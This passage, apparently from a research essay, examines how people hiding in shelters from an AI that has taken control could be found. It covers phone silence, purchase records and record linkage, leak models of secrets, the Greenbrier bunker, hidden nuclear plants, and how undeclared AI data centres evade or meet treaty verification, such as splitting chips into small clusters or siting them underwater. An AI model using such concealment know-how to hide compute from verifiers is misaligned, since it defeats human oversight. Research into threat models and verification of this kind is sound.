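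Writing style alone may be enough to identify someone. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who found that Claude Opus 4.7 could recognise her from as few as 124 words of an unpublished eulogy. McArdle has published a great deal, so most people should be harder to recognise, and Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* calls such reports "anecdata". In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang (2026) argues for proactive defences, but those come too late for posts already in an archive.

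An observer who knows a person's name but not the shelter's location can look up the person's phone, car and friends, along with the purchase and property records that may lead to it.

### When silence is the clue

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for work on nuclear fission and found that Britain, America and Germany had published nothing on it for two years. The missing papers let him infer that they were working on a bomb, but not where. He wrote to Stalin, who started a Soviet programme, as Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) recounts.

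Phone records allow the same reasoning about individuals. The digital-rights group EFF, citing Washington Post reporting, says the NSA recorded when a phone was turned off, for how long, and which nearby devices were also turned off. The Xinjiang system alerts officers when a phone, identity card or vehicle has gone "off-grid", and directs them to question relatives of people who can't be contacted.

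One person's phone going silent is very weak evidence that they are in a shelter. Suppose a country has 100 million phone users, and one in 1,000 goes silent in any month because of death, prison, emigration or a new number, for a total of 100,000 people. If a shelter's 100 occupants disappear in the same month, only about one silent person in 1,000 is in the shelter. The form that Xinjiang officers fill in lists innocent explanations, such as school, hospital or work elsewhere, and for a car, repairs or a loan to a friend.

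A group's silence is harder to explain than one person's. Among 100 people who know one another, ordinary causes would silence one person every ten months on average. Ten of them would almost never fall silent in the same month from independent causes, but silences often share a cause. The members of a ship's crew, an army unit, an Antarctic station or a religious retreat can all go quiet at once. Most of these groups appear in some register or news report, so an observer with all the records could rule them out. If a remaining group includes a surgeon, an electrician, a plant breeder and a ventilation engineer who once used the same forum, there are few innocent explanations.

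Even then, the observer knows who is missing but not where they are. If each person's trail ends at home and a car can travel 500 kilometres on a full tank, they could be anywhere in an area of up to 785,000 square kilometres, which is larger than France. The observer learns far more if the trails end on the same mountain road.

If everyone in a shelter is silent, Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a person's silence raises the odds that they are in one. A general collapse changes this calculation.

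| Situation | Share of other people who are silent | What silence does to the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 0.1% | multiplies them by 1,000 |
| Large blackout | 50% | doubles them |
| General collapse | 95% | raises them by about 5% |

People who enter a shelter as the networks fail are therefore hidden among everyone else, but the archive still shows anyone who entered a month earlier disappearing at a time when few others did. A refuge that is always occupied, as Jebari proposed, would be exposed in this way for years before any catastrophe. Rotating the occupants, as Hanson suggested, would make the exposure worse, because one group after another would go silent and return on a schedule.

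An AI takeover might not cause a collapse. If the networks kept running and most people kept using them, staying off them would be as suspicious as before.

### The price of never transmitting

A collapse that makes radio silence less noticeable also makes transmissions easier to detect. Today a short radio message is hidden among signals from billions of phones and routers. If most of those devices stopped working, the few remaining transmitters would be much easier to sort through. Some would be automatic devices like the lost environmental sensor, which could run for years with nobody nearby, but an observer could check those one at a time.

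The safest policy is to send nothing, which may be right for a shelter that only has to outlast a search. But a refuge is meant to help rebuild, and silent shelters can't warn one another of danger, share what they have learned or arrange to meet. One shelter could take the risk for the others by broadcasting news, but at one burst a month it would send 60 in five years. If the satellites have a one-in-six chance of receiving each burst, the figure used earlier, they would almost certainly receive at least one.

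Listening is much less dangerous than transmitting, because the signal a receiver leaks carries only tens of metres. In damp rock, the antenna must still be at or near the surface, and listening helps only if somebody trustworthy is transmitting. If every shelter only listens, none of them hears from the others. An AI that controls the radio stations could also broadcast a false all-clear. Codes agreed in advance would help the occupants recognise a real message, unless the AI had already captured a shelter that held them.

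Radio silence is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that the AI has gone or that it communicates by cable and laser. People sheltering from nuclear fallout can check the radiation outside with a meter, but no comparable instrument would tell people hiding from an AI whether it is still looking for them. The reference shelter has food for five years, so its occupants would eventually have to come out without knowing whether the search had ended.

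## Purchases, permits and people who know

Building a shelter creates records before anyone moves in, even if nobody carries a phone to the site. Somebody has to own the land, pay for the digging and order supplies, and each step usually adds an entry to someone else's database. The builders can't inspect or delete most of those entries.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can show | Who else creates one |
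|---|---|---|---|
| Land title | land registry | owner, boundaries, date of sale | every landowner |
| Permits | local authority | plans, size of the hole | anyone who builds |
| Contractors, hired machines | the firms, tax offices | site address, months of digging | farms, quarries, road crews |
| Air filters | makers, distributors | how much air the site needs | hospitals, laboratories |
| Generators | dealers, fuel suppliers | how much power it needs | farms, hotels |
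| Bulk food | wholesalers, hauliers | headcount times length of stay | schools, relief agencies |
| Medicine | pharmacies, prescribers | number and health of occupants | clinics, ships |
| Insurance | insurers | value and use of the building | most businesses |
| Bank transfers | banks on both sides | who paid whom, and when | everyone |

The quantities are often more revealing than the items. Anyone can order rice without attracting attention, but 110 tonnes of dry food, enough to feed 100 people for five years, needs an explanation when it is delivered to a farm with three registered residents.

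### How software joins the records

Software first has to work out which records refer to the same person. A land registry might list "J. Novak" as the owner of a hillside, while an equipment firm's records show that "Jan Novák" hired an excavator. By Bayes' rule, each detail that agrees multiplies the odds of a match by how often that detail agrees in records of the same person, divided by how often it agrees by chance in records of different people.

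Suppose the country has 50 million adults, so the odds that a randomly chosen one is the landowner are 1 to 50 million. Because clerks make typing errors, dates of birth agree in 95% of true matches. They also agree by chance in about one in 25,000 false matches, so agreement multiplies the odds by 23,750. If one person in 1,000 has the surname and it is spelled correctly 95% of the time, agreement on the surname multiplies the odds by another 950. The chance of a match is then 31%. If the two records also give the same town, where one person in 500 lives, and true matches agree on the town 80% of the time, the chance rises to 99.4%. This calculation treats the details as independent, but relatives often share a surname and a town.

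The next step is to turn the matched records into a graph, a network of points joined by links. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes a system that does this with Switzerland's company register. Its graph has points for companies, people, events and names. People connect to companies only through events, such as corporate resolutions, so the graph records why each person is linked to a company. Each company's point also lists its registered address, capital and stated business purpose. An AI agent answers questions in ordinary language by querying the graph several times. An analyst could ask which companies with no obvious need for land had bought some, and who had acted for them.

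Then the software looks for unusual combinations. Suppose a country has 10 million rural properties. Over ten years, one in 100 buys a large generator, one in 200 hires an excavator for months, one in 1,000 buys industrial air filters and one in 1,000 takes delivery of food by the tonne. If these activities were independent, the chance that even one property in the country had innocently done all four would be about 1 in 2,000. But a remote hotel or a mining camp might well do all four. If one property in 10,000 does, the software will flag 1,000 innocent properties.

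A list of that length is short enough for an imagery search. If each property covers 100 hectares, the software has to examine 100,000 one-hectare cells instead of 15 billion. At the earlier example's rate of one false alarm per million cells, it would probably raise none. In practice there would be more false alarms, because mining and hotel construction also involve digging. Still, the invoices give dates as well as addresses, so an analyst knows which months of the archive to check.

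### What shell companies hide

Buyers can break the link between themselves and a purchase by using a shell company, which exists mainly on paper. *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered* (2026) tested whether software could restore concealed links in leaked records of offshore companies. For isolated owners, who make up most of the data, the software's predictions were "a coin flip". A neural network trained on the graph of recorded links and a second prediction method did equally badly, and apparent successes came from errors in how the tests were set up. For other owners, success depended on how distinctive the owner was.

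That limit applies when an observer has to guess a hidden link from the pattern of visible ones. A level-one observer often has to guess because the bank that knows who the owner is is in another country. A level-two observer would have the bank's files and could look up who sent the money, unless someone had deceived the bank.

Even open company data can be hard to use. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) describes a graph of Chinese listed companies built from 18 years of financial records. Board members and other supporting entries outnumbered the companies by about 20 to 1, which made it harder for fraud-detection software to carry information between companies. Regulators also often discovered fraud long after it happened, so some companies labelled honest in the data were probably fraudulent. Software that learns to recognise shelters would have the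 same problem, because any undiscovered shelter in its training data would be labelled an ordinary property.

### Records from before the takeover

People who build a shelter today can guard against today's observers. They might keep the address from neighbours and reporters but describe the shelter accurately to an insurer, which has no reason to hunt them and could void the policy over a false description. If an AI later takes control of the insurer's computers, it gets that description.

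Builders can't withdraw the records of their purchases after a takeover. A single delivery can leave entries with the seller, the haulier, both banks and the tax office, and each may have backups. Businesses in many countries must keep their accounts for several years, and land registries keep titles indefinitely. Becoming more careful after a takeover protects only later purchases, and the builders of a well-stocked shelter will have bought nearly everything by then. People who applied for places in Vivos shelters can't withdraw their records either, because their applications are already on file.

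Published plans for refuges are another record that an AI could inherit. Hanson, Jebari, and Baum and colleagues all described what a good refuge would have, and any AI trained on academic papers may already have learned from their descriptions. These name no secret sites, but they indicate which supplies, skills and group sizes to look for. This partly makes up for the lack of known hidden shelters to train software on.

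A public proposal also identifies people who are interested in the idea. Suppose 100 hidden shelters exist, each with one organiser, and half of the organisers are among 100,000 people who have written about such shelters online. Checking those writers would find one organiser for every 2,000 people, compared with one for every 80 million if all 8 billion people in the world were checked. Public proposals are hard to avoid, though, because organisers who need donors and skilled recruits have to explain the project to strangers.

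Private drafts are more dangerous than published papers because they can contain the address. An organiser's email account may hold floor plans, contractors' quotes and a list of who is coming. Questions to a chatbot about ventilation for 100 people underground may also remain on a company's servers. Scher (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that researchers on secret AI projects benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, which often creates a paper trail for inspectors. Builders need notes at least as much, because a complicated structure is hard to build from memory.

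### Cash, paper and ordinary shopping

Not every purchase leaves a usable record. Cash hides the buyer's name, but not the withdrawal of a large sum or the truck that delivers the goods. The concrete invoices for a 1960s bunker may survive only on paper, or not at all. A level-two observer can't read unscanned paper unless it can get people to scan it, while a level-three observer could send robots to the archives.

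Lost data helps a shelter more than it may seem to. Suppose a shelter left ten revealing records, and each has a 70% chance of being on paper, deleted or otherwise out of reach. There is a 97% chance that at least one survives, but only a 35% chance that the observer has the four it might need to make an unusual combination. However, the builders can't find out which records have survived. Losses also tend to happen together, for example when a supplier goes bankrupt or a fire destroys an office.

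The best protection is probably to need only things that millions of other people buy. Scher thinks even a small group of AI chips, though more than an average consumer owns, would be "effectively undetectable", and rice and batteries are far more common than chips. If 100 households each bought an extra 10 kilograms of dry food a week, they would have 110 tonnes in a little over two years, and no single shopping bill would look odd. Blast doors and months of excavation are harder to hide this way. Dividing the shopping among 100 households also means many more people know there is something to hide.

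### Grimes's model of leaks

The physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a formula for how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, was mainly interested in showing that large conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer, would soon come out. For a group of constant size, when leaks are rare, the formula is very nearly

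L = 1 − exp(−Npt).

- L is the chance that the secret has come out by time t.
- N is the number of people who know it.
- p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident.
- t is the time in years.

Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets. The lowest value, 4.09 in a million, comes from the NSA's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed. The highest, 245 in a million, comes from faulty forensic work at the FBI. The third case, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, gave almost the same figure as the NSA. For a secret kept for ten years, the formula gives these results:

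| People who know | At the lowest leak rate | At the highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 91% |

A small core of organisers and trusted builders would number about fifty. A thousand people would include the contractors' crews, suppliers, former members and some of their families. Grimes calculated that, at the lowest leak rate, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5% risk of exposure. At the highest rate, the same calculation gives a limit of about 21 people, far fewer than the reference shelter's occupants.

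The gap between the two rates comes mostly from the headcounts. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of having come out by the time it did, and solved for p. That requires knowing N, which nobody does. For the NSA, Grimes used its entire staff of 30,000 over six years. Robbins objected in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (2017) that this includes the janitors, and that the real number could have been in the hundreds or tens. If it was 300, p is a hundred times higher, and the risk for 50 people over ten years rises from 0.2% to 18%. Grimes chose large headcounts to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt, which makes sense for arguing that a huge conspiracy would fail but makes the lowest rate a poor basis for trusting that a small secret is safe.

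The sample is also biased in the opposite direction. All three secrets came out, and secrets that were kept can't be included, so the true leak rate might be lower. Grimes acknowledged this but thought the generous headcounts outweighed it. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, doubts that anyone can tell, since nobody knows how many secrets have been kept.

The original paper also mistakenly applied the constant-group formula to groups whose members were dying off, so its curves showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time. As Robbins put it, "You can't make a conspiracy secret again!" Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the exponent with the risk summed over time, which can only grow. The results for constant groups, including those in the table, were unaffected. Grimes's *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*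 (2021) used the corrected form but kept essentially the same lowest leak rate, so the correction did not address the headcounts.

Under the corrected version, the risk to a shelter depends on the total person-years of knowledge about it. A builder who leaves after three months on the site still knows about it 20 years later.

Hagen's most serious objection is that one leak may not be enough to expose a secret. In 2006, Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the phone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and Congress took an interest, but little changed. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information before Snowden, who had documents to prove it. Researchers in the syphilis study had published their results in medical journals. By Grimes's definition, these secrets had leaked years before the dates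 he used to estimate p.

### The bunker under the Greenbrier

The Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in White Sulphur Springs, West Virginia, had a bunker underneath it for the whole United States Congress. Work began in about 1958, and the bunker stayed secret until 1992. To hide the excavation, the government built the bunker while the hotel was adding a publicly announced West Virginia Wing above it. Some of the excavated dirt went into extending the local airport, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades*.

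The bunker's depth is uncertain. Smithsonian magazine puts it 720 feet underground, while the Federation of American Scientists gives 20 feet. The smaller figure fits much better with the fact that the hotel rented out the largest rooms. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Greenbrier Bunker* (2018) explains that guests held events in an exhibition hall that blast doors would have sealed off in a war.

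The staff's cover was also partly real. In PBS's *Interview with Paul Fritz Bugas*, the man who ran the site from 1970 describes 12 to 15 government employees who posed as staff of a company called Forsythe Associates. They spent 15% to 20% of their time on audio and video work for the hotel and the rest on the bunker. They lived in nearby towns and dressed like other hotel workers.

The purchases were much harder to explain. The Federation of American Scientists reports 50,000 tons of concrete, which would be about 19,000 cubic metres, nearly twice the volume of the reference shelter. A contractor who had just installed 110 urinals in the "exhibit hall" asked the hotel's manager what he was going to exhibit. In KUNC's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* (2011), the hotel's historian, Robert Conte, recalls noticing many bathrooms, most of them for men. The Mosler Safe Company in Ohio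 made the blast doors, and Brookings has a photograph from about 1960 of Mosler workers beside one that weighed more than 20 tons. Software that joined records could have found the bunker from the unlikely link between a hotel and a 20-ton blast door.

Local people worked much of it out without software. According to Smithsonian magazine, many suspected within weeks that the wing was more than a hotel extension. They talked about it at home but not to outsiders, because the Greenbrier was by far the biggest employer and people were afraid of nuclear war and of losing their jobs. It also helped that most people wrongly thought the bunker was for the president, which the staff could truthfully deny.

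In 1992, the reporter Ted Gup received an anonymous tip. Conte understands that it came from someone in the federal government who objected to the cost of keeping the bunker after the Cold War. A source quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker* similarly suggested that people might be talking more freely because the Soviet Union had collapsed. People had less reason to keep the secret, and a model with a constant p does not account for that change. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) recounts that Gup also interviewed the first manager of the cover company, by then 76 and retired in Florida. According to Deseret News' *Hotel executive tried to stop story but government wouldn't help*, the hotel looked into Gup's background because he asked for a room in the West Virginia Wing, which nobody ever did. The Washington Times heard about the story and published it two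 days before Gup's article appeared in the Washington Post.

Grimes's formula can fit this history with almost any leak rate, because nobody counted the people who knew. The chance of exposure over the 34 years would be 0.7% with 50 people and the lowest rate, but more than 99.9% with 1,000 people and the highest rate. The history is a better test of the assumption that any leak ends the secret. That assumption fails here, because hundreds of people seem to have had a good idea of what was there and the bunker still stayed out of the newspapers for over three decades.

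The evidence needed to expose a shelter also depends on who is looking. Gup needed a tip, witnesses and enough proof to publish, whereas a hostile intelligence service would have needed only to believe the rumour, and would have had no reason to announce that it did. Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert AI projects and suggests rewarding them, citing an American financial regulator that has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI in control could make similar offers to anyone who had worked on a shelter, although it might not need to. The people of White Sulphur Springs shared their suspicions over dinner, and nobody wrote them down. Today some of that talk would be in text messages, all of which a level-two observer could read.

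## How hidden nuclear plants and undeclared data centres are found

Secret nuclear plants are a harder test of concealment than the Greenbrier bunker, which hardly anyone was looking for, because well-funded intelligence agencies have hunted for such plants since the Second World War. More recently, researchers have studied whether governments could find undeclared data centres, which they would have to do to enforce a treaty limiting AI.

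People searching for hidden nuclear plants concentrate on places that make bomb material. Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that getting this material is the hardest step in building a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. A country can produce plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1% to about 90%. Countries that have promised not to build bombs must declare their nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations.

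### Five secret sites

| Site | Work began | Outsiders knew | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calutron programme, Iraq | about 1982 | mid-1991 | a defector, then inspectors with post-war powers |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | about 2001 | August 2002 at the latest | intelligence tips and a dissident group |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 or earlier | some time before September 2009 | Western intelligence, then Iran's own letter |
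| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | about 2001 | early 2007 | photographs stolen by Israeli agents |
| Yongbyon centrifuge hall, North Korea | April 2009, by North Korea's account | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to visitors |

Iraq kept its secret the longest. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to calutrons, machines that the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A calutron fires charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends their path into a curve of radius

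r = √(2mV/q) / B,

where m is the mass of the atom, q its charge, V the voltage that accelerates it and B the strength of the field. Uranium-235 is 1.3% lighter than the common isotope, uranium-238, so its curve is about 0.6% tighter. In Iraq's larger machines, with a radius of 1.2 metres, the two kinds of atom landed about 15 millimetres apart after half a turn.

Iraq enriched uranium with calutrons, a method that other countries had given up because it uses so much electricity, and Western analysts were not looking for it. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre throughout the 1980s, but they checked only the material Iraq had declared. The largest calutron plant, at Tarmiya, drew its power through buried cables and lacked the security fence that analysts expected around a nuclear site. The coalition bombed it in the 1991 Gulf War without knowing what it was for.

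After the Gulf War, a defector described Iraq's uranium enrichment programme, and an American veteran of the Manhattan Project recognised calutron parts in inspectors' photographs. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the machines away from a base near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted to the programme the following month.

Natanz was much more visible. Iran dug huge pits in open desert for two centrifuge halls, then buried the halls. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and they use far less power than calutrons. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, a dissident group, named the site at a press conference in August 2002 and usually gets the credit for exposing it. Baker is persuaded by the argument that American intelligence had tipped off the IAEA first. Either way, satellites could photograph the pits, but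 somebody had to know that they weren't for an ordinary factory.

Iran put its next enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. It wrote to the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, four days before the American, British and French leaders announced it. Baker cites a report that Iran sent the letter only after learning that Western intelligence had found the site. Iran said construction began in 2007, but the IAEA bought old commercial satellite pictures that showed work there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. How Western agencies first found the site is still not public.

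By 2006, American analysts had noticed an odd building at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in Syria, but could not tell that it was a nuclear reactor. Its builders had added thin outer walls and a false roof to hide its North Korean design, and the site had no air defences. The reactor had never run, so it gave off no heat. Israeli agents then copied photographs of the interior from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, though accounts differ on whether they did so in London or Vienna. According to the Jewish Policy Center, an advocacy group, the evidence "blindsided" the Bush administration. Israel bombed the building in September 2007.

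The Syrian purchase records came last. Baker quotes an IAEA report that Syria's atomic energy commission bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral used in radiation shielding, between 2002 and 2006. Syria said the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration, and the commission stopped further deliveries after the reactor was destroyed. The IAEA didn't compare the papers with Syria's explanation until several years after they were written. A level-two observer, with every shipping record already on file, could have asked in 2003 why an atomic energy agency was buying so much barite for acid filtration.

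In November 2010, North Korea invited the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker to Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world, and showed him a hall of what his hosts said were 2,000 working centrifuges. They had installed the machines in an existing fuel factory. Satellites had recorded the building's new blue roof but not what was under it. The hosts said they had finished the installation in about 18 months. Hecker thought that was too fast for a first attempt and suspected that an earlier plant existed somewhere else.

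As far as the public record shows, nobody found any of these five sites by searching satellite pictures of a whole country for something unusual. The pictures mostly helped confirm and date a site after a person had pointed to it. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. None of the investigations began mainly through the IAEA's routine procedures. Those in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly or entirely with tips from intelligence agencies, while in Iraq a lost war had given the inspectors unusual powers.

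### The silo fields in the desert

In 2021, private researchers showed that a search can succeed using only commercial satellite images. Decker Eveleth found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in China's Gansu province, where work had begun only about a year earlier. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists soon found a second field, with about 110 silos, near Hami in Xinjiang, and Roderick Lee of the US Air Force's Air University found a third, smaller field in Inner Mongolia.

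The researchers knew to look for inflatable domes because China had already put them over silos at a training area. The new fields had the same domes, spaced roughly 3 kilometres apart in a grid. The domes stopped cameras from seeing into the holes, but they also marked where each hole was. A field is much easier to find than a single silo because the pattern repeats. Software that missed nine domes in ten would still find about twelve of the 120 at Yumen, and a person who saw twelve domes on a grid would check the other points.

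China may not have tried very hard to hide the fields, since missiles deter an enemy better if the enemy knows about them. US Strategic Command implied that it was not surprised by the discoveries. A government may learn of a site before the public does, so the date of a public discovery is only the latest that the government could have found out.

A single shelter would have no grid connection and no known design for an observer to look for. If several groups followed the same published design, they would lose some of that protection, because an observer who found one shelter would know what the others look like.

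### How often the agencies get it wrong

Studies of nuclear intelligence seem to reach contradictory conclusions. Alex Bollfrass compared the Cold War records of American, British and German agencies. He wrote in Good Authority that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong about half the time. He added that since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress had been ten times as common as overestimates.

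*Misunderestimation*, a 2006 conference paper, found almost the reverse. It examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons, and concluded that overestimates were much more frequent than either underestimates or correct estimates. The paper seems to be an early version of a 2014 article by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount. In *Weapons grade*, Koch reports that Montgomery later counted nine overestimates in 16 programmes, and that his explanation was that analysts' conclusions tended to follow the policy of the day.

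The researchers disagree partly because Bollfrass counted individual estimates and Montgomery counted whole programmes. An agency that correctly reports year after year that a country has no bomb, then exaggerates in the one year that matters, does well by the first method and badly by the second. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) instead measured whether the United States judged other countries' intentions correctly. It covered nearly 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966. Close to 80% of those that could be tested were right, and accuracy improved greatly after the 1950s. None of these percentages measures the chance of finding a hidden building, since an analyst in 1990 could have been right that Iraq wanted a bomb while knowing nothing about Tarmiya.

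Later discoveries can also change the scores. Montgomery counted North Korea among the overestimates and doubted American claims that it had a developed programme for enriching uranium with centrifuges. Koch's article reported those doubts in 2010, the same year North Korea showed Hecker the hall of 2,000 centrifuges. American officials may still have exaggerated the programme when they first warned about it.

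Bollfrass found that analysts did worse on large, complicated programmes and on programmes that imported many of their parts, even though imports leave paperwork. More records may therefore not make a secret easier to find. British and American agencies watched the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's purchases and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Arms Control Wonk's *Failures of Intelligence* (2014) attributes some failures of this kind to compartments within the intelligence agencies, which keep one analyst from seeing what another has. A level-two observer would have no such compartments and could read every invoice, so it might do much better than past analysts.

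It is unclear how much AI has already changed how easily a secret weapons programme can be hidden or found. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) argues that inspections and intelligence kept the odds of an undetected programme low for much of the period since the Cold War, but that this may be changing. AI can help a state conceal its work as well as help others find it, and the searchers' bureaucracies are slow.

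### The sites that nobody found

The table includes only sites that were eventually discovered, so it makes hiding look harder than it is. Suppose 20 secret plants start operating in the same year, and each has a 10% chance of being found in any year that it is still secret. Outsiders would find about 13 of them within ten years, and a historian who studied only those 13 would conclude that a plant stays secret for less than five years on average. If outsiders kept searching until they had found all 20, the average would be ten years.

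Secret discoveries bias the record in the opposite direction, because intelligence agencies often keep a find to themselves so that they can go on watching the site, as Western agencies apparently did with Fordow. An agency may already know about a site that the public, or the people inside it, think is undiscovered.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear weapons programmes remain completely unknown. A state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know that it has one, and new governments sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. South Africa's president announced in 1993 that the country had built six bombs and dismantled them. Neither reason applies to a shelter, which has no deterrent value, so the nuclear record is little help in estimating how many secret shelters, if any, remain undetected today.

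### Data centres seen from outside

An AI treaty would create a similar search for undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre has to be before outsiders can no longer find it. The paper measures size in H100s, widely used Nvidia AI chips that each need about a kilowatt, counting the surrounding equipment.

Their answer depends mostly on cooling. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, which usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings over about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

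| Chips | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers, large water-cooled plant | very large buildings, heavy industry |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | a few ordinary outdoor units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

A 100-kilowatt data centre fits into a 12-metre shipping container, and Koopmanschap and Barten found nothing distinctive about it from the outside. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they would still show only an ordinary air conditioner.

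The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. In its test, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the only four below that threshold, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate for small data centres, since a classifier that normally found half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The hit rate also does not show how many false alarms the classifier would raise in a search of all the world's buildings.

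Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. The threshold also assumes that nobody is hiding the building. If a state conceals its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think a searcher can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

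Electricity records also reveal less about small sites. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but a steady 10-megawatt load could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone had 137 identified cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. A steady 100-kilowatt load is even harder to identify, because it could come from any of millions of shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges. An operator running on its own generators would have no electricity bills, though there may be records of its fuel purchases.

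### Counting the chips instead

Searchers can also trace a data centre's parts from the factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, so observers at their factories could count nearly all of these parts as they leave.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing, used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the number of chips in the largest hidden cluster.

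Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. In a separate project, Epoch AI identified buildings that held about 15% of the chips. It looked only for the largest data centres, so a fuller search would find more, but the gap between 78% and 15% is still wide.

A million missing chips in one place would draw about a gigawatt and would be hard to overlook, but they could be spread out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. A million chips would make 200 such clusters, each drawing about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes and less than the 10-megawatt threshold. Networks can link distant clusters to train one AI system, though less efficiently. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips from the factory onward and relying less on finding the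 buildings.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), also gives satellite pictures a supporting role. Its main checks are devices in or attached to the chips, along with whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. In its assessment, the effectiveness of intelligence work is "unclear", and that of whistleblower programmes probably depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are.

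A group of 100 people could also be split across five shelters. Each shelter would give off a fifth as much heat and need a fifth as much digging as a single large one, and if one were found, the people in the others might survive. But each would need its own entrance, doctor and air supply, and an observer would have five chances to find at least one. Chips in separate buildings can work together over a cable, but people in separate shelters would have to communicate or travel to form the community of 100 that Hanson took as the minimum.

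### Under the sea and under the ground

Water hides a building well and carries its heat away, so some analysts have worried about secret data centres on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 75 to 100 steel pods about 35 metres down, drawing 150 to 200 megawatts. Real examples are far smaller. Microsoft's best-known test pod, which spent two years off Orkney, used 240 kilowatts.

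If a current carries the heat away, the water warms by

ΔT = P/(Cvwd),

where P is the heat output, C is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, v is the speed of the current, and w and d are the width and depth of the water that takes up the heat. Natural variation easily hides a rise of 0.3 °C. For 200 megawatts released into a layer 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep, the formula gives a current of 0.17 metres per second, slower than a stroll and common along open coasts. In a calm lake or inlet, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which a satellite might detect.

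Sound is a slightly better clue. Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating microphone could pick up the cluster from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, and most of that range lies within waters that a coastal state controls. Cameras and radar can't detect a pod at that depth. A searcher would probably have to send an underwater robot with sonar to confirm what was there.

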